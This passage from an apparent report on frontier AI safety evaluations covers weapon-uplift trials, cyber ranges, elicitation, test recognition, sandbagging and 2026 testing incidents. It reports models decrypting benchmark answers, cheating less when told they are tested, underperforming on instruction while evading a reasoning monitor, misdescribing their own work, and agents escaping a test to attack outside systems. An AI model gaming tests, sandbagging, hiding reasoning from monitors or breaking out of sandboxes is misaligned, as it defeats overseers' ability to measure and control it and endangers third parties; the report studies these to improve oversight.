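In the model group, 60 people requested materials. If all of them had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at the handwork. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore much less reassuring about current models than about the ones it tested.

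### Trials that end with a plan

Companies more often ask volunteers to write a plan than to carry one out. Writing a plan takes days instead of months and needs no laboratory, but experts then have to guess whether the plan would work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic compared the model with the internet because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative.

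Amazon has since run a far larger trial, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The table compares it with three exercises from Anthropic's 2026 system cards.

| Exercise | Participants | Comparison | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, weapon plans (Gupta and colleagues) | 527 non-experts, divided among four kinds of weapon | Unreleased model or internet search | One or two days | Uplift above Amazon's limit for radiological weapons only |
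| Claude Mythos Preview, virus protocol (Anthropic) | PhD-level biologists, 12 with the model and 6 without | Internet only | 16 hours | Significantly better protocols with the model, but 4.3 critical errors on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, catastrophic scenario (Anthropic) | 10 PhD-level biologists | None | Up to 16 hours | No plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed |
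| Claude Mythos 5.1, crop protection (Anthropic) | Five teams of biologists and AI experts | Specialist and generalist biologists, all with the model | 16 hours | Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

Amazon's participants had basic education in the relevant science, except in the nuclear scenario, which required none. Each received a fictional attacker's life story, a target and a budget. One group planned with the model from the start, another planned without it, and the third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts who did not know which plans involved the model then scored each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

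Amazon counted an uplift as material only if it was statistically significant, came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans made from scratch and in revised plans. This demanding rule can miss a large relative change when the outcome is rare. One panel of experts gave the biological plans made with the model an average 2.6 per cent chance of causing mass casualties. Even if the plans made without the model had scored 0 on that panel's scale of 0 to 100, the model would have added only 2.6 points, short of the 10 required. The model could have reached the threshold on other measures, such as accuracy, but it did not.

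The comparison of revised plans has the opposite flaw. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day of work.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by training the model against such requests and updating its filters. In a repeat of the test, the model no longer exceeded the limit. This shows the safeguards worked on these participants, but not that the model had lost the ability.

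In the virus protocol exercise, experts checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Biologists averaged 6.6 errors with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Reducing the errors from six to four doesn't make a plan work unless the person carrying it out notices and corrects the rest. The groups were also so small that the averages are uncertain. Biologists using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than with Opus 4.6, though they had four days instead of three in which to use their 16 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors without a human partner, so the biologists seem to have added little.

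The crop exercise used a defensive task in place of an attack. Teams had to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease so that Anthropic could test whether the model made up for a lack of specialist knowledge. The best generalist team beat one of the two specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team attempted it without the model, so the exercise did not measure uplift. The result bears directly on Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, which concerns models that can replace a rare specialist. However, five teams are too few to establish whether the model can do that, and the specialists noticed a technical problem that the model had missed.

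A trial can also compare a model with another model instead of with the internet. The developer Reflection had novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, some with its own unreleased model and some with Kimi K3, a Chinese competitor (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This measures marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what attackers already have. If the two groups had done equally well, Reflection could have argued that its model added nothing, but not that either model was safe. Reflection describes the trial as small and not statistically significant, and used it as one input among several.

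### Why finding no effect is weak evidence

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. If the success rate is p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives 80 per cent power. Detecting a rise in success from 5 to 15 per cent requires about 140 people in each group, and detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent requires about 430. None of the trials above had groups that large for any one kind of weapon.

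Active Site had expected 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish, and about 75 people in each group would have been plenty to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and only 6.6 per cent of the control group finished. At that rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the success rate to about 12 per cent.

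Small trials in which everyone fails are even easier to misread. Suppose 30 people use a model and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 10 per cent, this would still happen about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰), so the result can't rule out a rate of nearly 10 per cent, which would be alarming for a weapon that could kill very large numbers of people.

An early RAND study, described by Gupta and colleagues, compared the attack plans of 15 teams with and without the models of summer 2023 and found no significant difference (p = 0.64). With so few teams, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

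Besides having too few volunteers, a trial can be too short or use volunteers who are too inexperienced. Forty per cent of the model group in Boston never uploaded a picture, though one might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Attackers with more time could learn to use the models better and use tools that other people later build around the models. But more use alone is not enough, since volunteers who used the models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used them little.

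Trials can still rule out large effects if they report the uncertainty interval as well as whether the difference was significant. The difference in Boston wasn't significant, but the pooled estimate makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 more than tripled novices' success on a typical task.

### What the organisers supply

A trial can also make an attack look easier than it is. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory, materials, safety training and a clear goal for each task. It split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. An attacker would have to choose a goal, obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, and make all the steps work together.

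These obstacles affect people with and without a model, so they reduce the difference in success rates more than the ratio. Suppose that a model raises success in the laboratory from 5 to 15 per cent, and that only one attacker in 50 would get as far as a working laboratory. The chance of completing the attack still triples, from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent, but the increase is 0.2 percentage points instead of 10.

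If the model also helped with the obstacles that the trial removed, for example by finding suppliers, the trial would understate the uplift. METR considers it an open question whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what happens outside them.

### How uplift becomes a risk estimate

The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential attackers, the chance that they try, and their chance of success in real conditions. All the numbers in the following example are invented:

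- 10,000 people have the motive and a basic scientific education.
- Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious attempt in a given year, which means 10 attempts a year.
- One attempt in 50 gets past the obstacles outside the laboratory.
- The model raises success in the laboratory from 5 to 15 per cent.

The model then adds 10 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If an attack killed 100,000 people on average, that would be 2,000 expected deaths a year.

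A trial can measure only the last item on the list. The others have to be guessed, because few people have tried such an attack and people who consider one don't report it in surveys. If the number of attempts and the share that get past the other obstacles could each be ten times higher or lower, the estimate ranges from one additional attack in 5,000 years to two a year. By comparison, a trial with 140 people in each group that found a rise from 5 to 15 per cent would put the uplift between about 3 and 17 percentage points. A larger trial would narrow that range but hardly change the uncertainty about the overall risk.

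The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't affect how many people try. If an expert assistant made an attack seem feasible and doubled the attempts to 20 a year, successful attacks would rise from 0.01 to 0.06 a year, so the model would add 0.05 a year instead of 0.02. Trials that assign people a goal can't measure how the model changes the number of attempts.

Researchers can also ask forecasters how a trial result would change their estimate of the risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Before they knew the Boston results, their median estimate was that 27 per cent of the people with models would finish. The virologists were furthest from the actual result, at 40 per cent.

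They also estimated the chance that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent. The median fell to 0.2 per cent among those who took part again after the results came out. If a future trial found success rates of 25 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

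A fivefold uplift would roughly double the forecasters' estimate of the risk. That seems reasonable, since novices in laboratories are only one possible source of an outbreak. But the forecasters had no better data on attackers than anyone else, and they had just overestimated the models' effect. The survey is good evidence of how much informed people think such a trial matters, but much weaker evidence of the actual risk.

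### Attacks on simulated networks

To test models for autonomous cyberattacks, testers use a cyber range, an isolated copy of the kind of network an organisation might have. The model gets a goal, such as reaching a certain computer, and has to find its own way there. It searches for other machines, exploits weaknesses, gains wider access and moves on. Testers record how many stages it completes and check what happened on the machines instead of relying on the model's account. They don't need a control group, because they are testing whether the model can complete an attack without people.

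Scores have risen quickly. In October 2025, *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the best models, had a 50 per cent success rate on its cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview able to attack a small company's network from start to finish without help. Two months later, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, reported that frontier systems could complete a substantial part of realistic attacks on company-like networks. The systems also found flaws that the testers had not planted, and altered their attack code to get past defences on individual machines. According to Mathur's account of the tests, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the hardest cybersecurity simulation by November.

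A success on a cyber range is stronger evidence than a good plan for a biological weapon, because the model has carried out the attack instead of describing it. Even a low success rate matters. If a model completes an attack in one run out of ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent runs has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). On a real network, however, a failed run might alert the defenders, and the attacker might not be able to complete all 20.

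A range without people or software that respond to attacks shows what a model could do to an organisation that isn't watching for intruders, so AISI's caution about real defenders applies even to a perfect score. Once the best models complete a range, testers learn more by adding active defenders than by adding more computers.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have run out of its computing budget or lacked a tool that an attacker would have. A failure on a range also doesn't show that a model falls below thresholds based on how much it helps people. A model that gets stuck halfway could still be very useful to a hacker who can do the missing step, and testing that would require a trial with volunteers, as in biology.

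### How often to run the trials

A company can rerun a cyber range for every new model, but not an eight-week laboratory trial. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. The volunteers received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, so the result can't be attributed to any single model.

The Forum therefore suggests running such trials periodically to measure the risk from the current generation of models. Companies could then apply the result to models representative of that generation. METR proposes a trial about every six months that would test several models together and show how far companies can trust their quicker tests. If novices gained nothing from models that scored below 50 per cent on a troubleshooting test and a lot from models that scored above 70, companies would know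 which scores to worry about. So far, the Boston trial shows that models can beat most virologists on a test without giving novices a detectable advantage, but it doesn't show at what score the advantage begins.

METR says that most of the cost is fixed and that letting participants use another model is straightforward. That is true if participants can choose freely among several models, as they did in Boston. But a separate estimate for each model requires a separate group, and the sample sizes above show how quickly the number of participants grows. Periodic trials are therefore better suited to measuring what the best available models make possible than to ranking companies' products.

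Results also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and the analysis of the models' mistakes followed in November. Even with a trial every six months, a company would often be applying results to models that no volunteer had used. That is acceptable for an online service if the company can tighten the safeguards when the next result is worrying. But a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so it needs the evidence before it releases a model for download.

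Forecasters expected only 7 per cent of people with models to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They made these estimates before the analysis of the wrong advice was published. *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that Reflection has begun early work on laboratory trials for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of hands-on skills. Until such trials show how well novices do with current models, METR advises building safeguards first, because they take months to develop and a company that waits for an alarming result will not have them ready.

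## How can testers know that a low score is a real limit?

A low score may mean that a model lacks an ability, but it may also mean that the testers wrote poor prompts, gave the model too little time or counted its refusals as failures, or that the model underperformed on purpose. Testers can fix most of their own mistakes through better elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. Deliberate underperformance is harder to deal with. There is strong evidence that recent models recognise many tests and some evidence that they then behave differently, but hardly any that a model has hidden a dangerous ability without being told to.

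### What an attacker could get out of a model

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing what a determined attacker could get from a model, not only what it does by default, because attackers can try many phrasings, copy tricks that other people have posted, and connect the model to tools its developer never offered.

Prompts are the easiest thing to improve, and small changes to them can matter. Anthropic has warned that results may change with the order of the answer options, or when a question is open-ended instead of multiple-choice (Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). Testers can also surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it run code, keep notes and check its own work. They can give it more computing time per answer to reason for longer, or have many copies work on the same problem.

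Safety training teaches models to refuse some requests, which hides abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) or basic further training. Companies therefore keep versions that refuse less, often called "helpful-only" models, solely for testing, and may train them further in the ability they are concerned about.

Drawing out a model's full ability can conflict with testing it safely. Ryan reports that, after incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. An attacker's model will usually have internet access, so a test without it may understate the danger.

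Sometimes a low score comes from a faulty test. OpenAI found that the public grading software for one cyber benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, could not accurately trace flaws to their causes, which capped scores, so OpenAI added a second check by an AI agent. In one of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, GPT-6 Astra scored 0 per cent, although its predecessor had scored 7.6 per cent. The flaw OpenAI described in that test would have raised scores, so it doesn't explain the zero. When a newer model does worse than an older one, testers should check for a broken test or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the weakness is real.

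### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at an attack on 2 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At $50 in computing time per attempt, all 100 would cost $5,000, which a criminal group could easily pay.

If a model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts, a tester who makes only 20 attempts has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no success (0.98²⁰). To be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below 2 per cent, the tester would need about 149 failures in a row. But a rate just below 2 per cent is still dangerous if an attacker can try 100 times. To show with the same confidence that such an attacker has at most a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, the tester would need about 2,840 failures in a row.

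Few companies could run that many long attacks, so it helps to record how close failed attempts came. ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser software, has 16 intermediate goals, and OpenAI gives a model credit for each one it reaches in any of five attempts. A model that keeps reaching the last stage before a working attack is a much greater concern than one that makes no progress, though both have a success rate of zero.

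The calculation for 100 attempts assumes that they are independent and that the attacker can tell when one has worked. Attackers usually can in cybersecurity, but checking a single answer in biology may take weeks in a laboratory, so repetition helps much less. An average can also mislead. More attempts help a model that scores 2 per cent on 50 tasks if it has a small chance of solving each one, but not if it always solves the same one and never solves the others.

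### How much effort is enough

Testers can't try everything, so the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to match their effort to the effort a realistic attacker would make. An attacker with little money or skill would rely on free tools and well-known jailbreaks. A sophisticated one might remove the model's safety restrictions altogether. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* gives two examples of attackers: someone who misuses a model through the developer's online service, and someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power or data to train it much further.

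The same brief advises against assuming an attacker with unlimited resources. That seems right, since such an attacker could train a dangerous model from scratch, so the test would reveal nothing about the model being tested.

When a model is only slightly better than the last one, testers can use earlier assessments to estimate how much better prompts and tools would help. After a big jump in ability, they need new experiments, because methods that did little for a weaker model may do much more for a stronger one. Testers also have to determine why the model failed. A badly connected tool is easy to fix, and attackers would fix it. Some attackers might overcome other limits in certain settings, while some failures reflect real gaps in ability. Only those real gaps can support a claim that the model is safe without safeguards.

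This matching depends on guesses about attackers, and a company in a hurry has a reason to assume they will make little effort. The company can help outsiders judge whether a real attacker would go further by publishing the number of attempts, the computing budget and the tools it allowed.

### How much elicitation has changed results

OpenAI's tests of Astra show that how refusals are scored can determine whether a model beats the experts. Counting refusals as correct added about 27 percentage points on the tacit knowledge test, which moved Astra from below the experts to above them. It added only about 7 points on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Astra was far above the experts either way. SecureBio ran the virology test on a pre-release version and left out refused questions. Its result, 57.8 per cent, was between OpenAI's two figures.

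Counting refusals as right gives only an upper limit. A version that refuses less lets the company measure the ability instead of assuming it. OpenAI ran such a version on tests for its higher biology threshold:

| Test | Astra | Version that refuses less | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
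| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The differences are small and go in both directions, so refusals probably did not keep Astra below these thresholds. Better tools or further training might still raise its scores. OpenAI tried several kinds of prompts and scaffolding, and describes all its results as a lower bound on what the model can do.

Results also depend on users' skill. Many of the volunteers in the Boston laboratory trial, for example, never showed the models a picture of their work. A trial with novices shows only what novices actually get from a model, so a company that expects attackers to learn needs a test by experts to show what a skilled user could get.

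### Why results expire

A model's abilities can grow after release even if its developer doesn't change it. People find better prompts and build new tools around it, often quickly, and an attack that took too many attempts at launch may become practical a few months later.

Suppose a company's threshold is 60 per cent and its new model scores 52. If better tools raised the scores of earlier models by 10 points in the year after their release, the new model will probably cross the threshold within a year. The company could set its limit at 50 to allow for this, or release the model and test it again after six months. Retesting is enough only if the company can still add safeguards after release.

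The tested model must also be close to the one the company releases. Developers often test a snapshot from late in training and then continue training it. Some are trying to check automatically that later changes stay within acceptable limits. The Forum considered these techniques unreliable in 2025 and noted that developers made cautious assumptions about what the remaining training would add.

According to thezvi, the version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that METR tested before release was better at AI research than the released one. If a stronger version stays below a threshold, the released model should too, but if the stronger version crosses it, the released model may still be below it. Thezvi finds it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the release to stay below its AI research threshold. He bases this on the difference between the versions, which could have other causes.

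Safeguards can also change after testing. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's system card for the model of that name, reports in a note dated 11 June that the company had changed how one set of safeguards behaved. The capability results still hold after such a change because they concern the model without safeguards, but the company has to test the safeguards again.

### Models that recognise tests

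All of this assumes the model is performing as well as it can. In April 2025 the Forum wrote that models underperforming on their own initiative did not yet appear to be a significant risk. However, it expected future models to become better at recognising tests, and they have since done so.

The simplest evidence is what models write in their reasoning before they answer. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests in October 2025 because Claude Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was being tested. A year later, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found such statements in 41.1 per cent of its samples from Astra, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 with the same amount of reasoning. When Astra reasoned for as long as it could, the figure rose to 50.6 per cent. This is a problem for testers because they need long reasoning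 to see a model's best performance.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 wrote that they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security. Such statements may understate how often models recognize tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, regardless of what the model wrote.

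Models can detect tests because tests contain mistakes. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) lists the clues OpenAI has identified: invented data, tools that return inconsistent answers, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Newer models may recognize a setting as artificial even if earlier models did not.

But models also write that they are being tested when they are not. In an OpenAI study, six models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 5 to 24 per cent of comparable cases from real use.

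Most of these figures come from tests of behaviour, where the model is supposed to treat the situation as real. It matters less if a model recognises a capability test. A set of virology questions is obviously an exam, and students usually try harder when they know they are being examined. The danger is that a model might do worse because it recognises the test.

### Models that behave differently when they recognise a test

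A model can score higher if it recognises the test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online, so answers obtained this way were not evidence of that skill, although finding and decrypting them took considerable skill of another kind.

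Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe than it is. The OpenAI study measured how often models respected warnings they met during their work, such as a message denying access to a file. All six models did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. What they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than noticing that it was a test. Models that guessed its purpose correctly respected the warning 61 per cent of the time. Those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 23 per cent of the time, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. The researchers studied only six models and matched the test cases to real ones only approximately.

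*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, which changed only one thing. Models were given a task that they could complete by cheating, with or without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly moved, from 57 to 53 per cent. Because the line was the only difference, it almost certainly caused the drop, but the work took only a couple of days and used a single task. The experiment also measured willingness to cheat, and a model that cheats less when watched may not be hiding any skill.

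Anthropic has tried to measure how a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how the choices changed, or by how much. This is a serious gap, because the audit is too favourable if the model was more careful in those transcripts, and too harsh if it was more careless because nothing seemed real.

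### Models that hide an ability

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that recognizes a test is sandbagging only if it also has the ability being tested and deliberately doesn't use it.

Models can underperform on purpose when told to. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 400 multiple-choice questions on dangerous knowledge and instructed them to underperform. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent, enough to put a model on the safe side of many thresholds. OpenAI also checked whether a second AI system, monitoring the models' reasoning, could identify which questions they had missed on purpose. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still caught nearly every case for Sol, but fewer than 11 per cent for Astra. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

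This was a test of ability, since the models were following instructions. Astra did not try to disguise its reasoning when OpenAI told it to underperform and told it about the monitor but did not ask it to avoid detection. There is much less evidence that models sandbag on their own initiative. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no instances of this. OpenAI's result makes such findings less reassuring than they would have been a year earlier, although OpenAI tested its own model and monitor, not Anthropic's.

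Even so, Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it didn't like. His informed opinion deserves attention, but it is not a measurement of sandbagging.

A model can also underperform without hiding anything. The testing group Goodhart Labs asked Fable 5.2 to solve hard mathematical problems without a calculator. In some runs, the tool for entering answers could also do calculations. The model gave up within three minutes in 12 of 17 runs with this shortcut and in 6 of 19 without it, even though it rarely used the shortcut to cheat. It also solved more problems per run without the shortcut (HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*). The gap in how often it gave up is 39 percentage points, but with so few runs the 95 per cent interval extends from about 9 to 69. This looks more like a model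 saving effort than one concealing what it can do, but in either case the score understates its capability.

### How testers check

Reading the model's reasoning is the most direct check. OpenAI also uses it to track what it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or supervise it instead of just doing the task. OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in both capability and alignment tests, and warns that it may not stay visible in the written reasoning. Astra already controls its written reasoning much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests by AISI, Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for Sol.

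Testers should also compare what a model writes about its work with what it actually did. Peralice at first mistook several of Fable 5.2's flagged runs for grading errors because the model's description looked honest, but the code showed that the description was false.

Interpretability methods examine a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on the model being honest. Researchers look for the patterns that appear when a model treats something as a test, and can then suppress them and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes such experiments from 2025. They give direct evidence about whether recognising a test affects behaviour, but researchers have to find the right pattern, and suppressing it may also affect other aspects of the model.

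A third method is to compare results across conditions. OpenAI used simulated tools to replay the last step of 54,218 real coding tasks with Astra and with Sol. Astra produced 53 per cent fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. On the tasks where neither model had written anything about being tested, the reduction was about 57 per cent, so stated recognition of the test does not explain the improvement, though unstated recognition still might. The simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. When a judge compared Astra's replay with the original, it picked the replay as the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean that it could not tell them apart.

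In capability tests, testers can usefully compare a model's scores on different versions of the same task, on different tests of the same skill, and before and after further training. If a small amount of training raises a score from 40 to 80 per cent, the model probably had most of the ability already. Comparing the model with an older one is less reliable, because a greatly improved model could underperform to its predecessor's level, which would look like ordinary slow progress.

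Tests by different organisations can also reveal a discrepancy, as they did with GPT-6.2 Astra's biology scores. The discrepancy is a good reason not to treat the lower scores as the model's limit. It doesn't prove that the model held back, because the two sets of tests may have measured different skills.

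## When should testing happen, and what if a model is dangerous before release?

A company that tests a model just before release can still prevent most misuse by the public. But by then, someone may have stolen the model, staff may have used it for weeks, or the model may have done damage on its own. During 2026, models under test at several organisations reached outside systems. OpenAI paused some of its training twice and now requires a safety review before its staff may use a new model.

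### From planned training run to release

The table shows which assessment fits each stage. It follows the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report, except that the figure for simulations comes from the Boston laboratory trial.

| Stage | Assessment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Estimate of how far the model will exceed earlier ones, with threat modelling if it may be dangerous | No standard figure |
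| During training | Leading indicators, such as automated benchmarks | Continuous |
| After training | Relative capability assessment | Days |
| After training, if the model may be near a threshold | Bottleneck assessment | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| After training, if no bottleneck remains | Threat simulation assessment | Eight weeks for the Boston trial, but much less on a simulated network |
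| Limited early access | Further tests by the company and outside specialists | As long as the limited access lasts |

Threat modelling before training costs little compared with training, and it gives the company choices it won't have later. If the assessment team expects a model to be dangerously good at biology, the company can leave certain texts out of the training data. To remove them after training, it would have to retrain the model from the start.

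Tests during training are harder to interpret than tests of the finished model. A half-trained model may fail a benchmark only because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. Researchers also can't reliably predict a model's final abilities from early versions, so a low score during training doesn't justify skipping later tests.

The durations in the table apply only if testing turns up nothing unexpected. A bottleneck assessment takes longer if the first results show a need for more experts or a simulation, so a company that schedules its launch two weeks after training ends leaves no time to deal with worrying results. Some developers install safeguards strong enough for the worst result they think possible, then give a few trusted partners access while testing continues. If the model is much more capable than earlier ones, these developers may restrict it to essential teams until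 the safeguards are in place.

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, company frameworks typically set out when to test a model, both before and after deployment.

### What the timing depends on

The Forum says the timing of tests depends on the type of risk, the size of the jump in capability, and whether the company can reverse a release.

When to test depends mostly on the type of risk. A novice who wants help with a weapon usually can't use a model until the company releases it, so the company can assess that danger late in development. But a foreign intelligence service could steal the model during training and use it without the safeguards the company planned to add.

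People inside the company are another danger. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with versions that lack the public model's protections. A malicious employee could misuse one of these versions or pass it to a foreign government.

A model that acts on its own could also do harm before release, and one that deceives its testers could undermine the assessment. Such a model has more opportunities to do so when the company's staff use it. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. A model used this way could sabotage experiments, including those meant to check whether its successor is safe. Thresholds for automated AI research concern work inside the company, so a model can cross one without being released.

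A company can partly control how much more capable each new model is than the last. If it improves its models in small, planned steps, it is less likely to be surprised by what the next one can do. It can also try a training method at small scale and test the resulting model before committing to a large training run.

Being able to reverse a release helps with harms that grow gradually. If more and more criminals use an online model for fraud, the company can notice and tighten its filters. Tightening them later won't help against a single attack that kills many people before anyone knows about it. A stolen model is also as hard to recall as one that people have downloaded.

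The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards earlier for more dangerous models. At the "High" level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At "Critical", it must also have them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is sensible, but it works only if OpenAI finds out early enough that a model is "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have "Critical" cyber abilities and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, but agents in one of its tests had already broken into another company's systems.

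### Tests in which models reached outside systems

That break-in happened in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

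METR's account is the best independent evidence about the incident, though it has gaps. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 very long transcripts, mostly using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible to solve, which the benchmark's developers had not intended. Testers usually worry that such faulty tasks distort the score, but here they also gave the agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

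The number of agents also matters, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. If each of 30,000 independent agents had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something like this, the chance that at least one would do so would be 95 per cent (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰). Once agents can communicate, one is enough, because others can join it. Testers therefore can't rely on a model just because it almost always behaves well.

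AISI had its own incident the same month. In 9 of 43 runs of a cyber test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations, including by trying to get malicious code into public software. A person caught the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed Mythos 5 internet access to give it the same resources as an attacker, so the model did not escape. AISI's *Incident Report* admits that it had accepted the risk of allowing this access for weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its staff stopped the test within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring rather than from anything built to watch the test.

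In October, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

Anthropic also found four cases in which Claude models gained access to outside systems during tests built by one partner. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed one from January, which Anthropic didn't discover until August.

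A test supplier can pass the same mistake to several customers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' public disclosures to a single faulty scenario. The article recommends that buyers ask whether a supplier could identify, months later, which of their tests a newly discovered fault had affected. This matters for the results as well as for security, because a company may have cited those tests when deciding to release a model.

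Meta has disclosed testing incidents in which a model reached beyond its test environment, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says the disclosure concerned Meta's coding model. Counting OpenAI and Anthropic, half of the Forum's six members have had such incidents, so one company's carelessness is unlikely to be the cause.

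### Pauses and staged reviews

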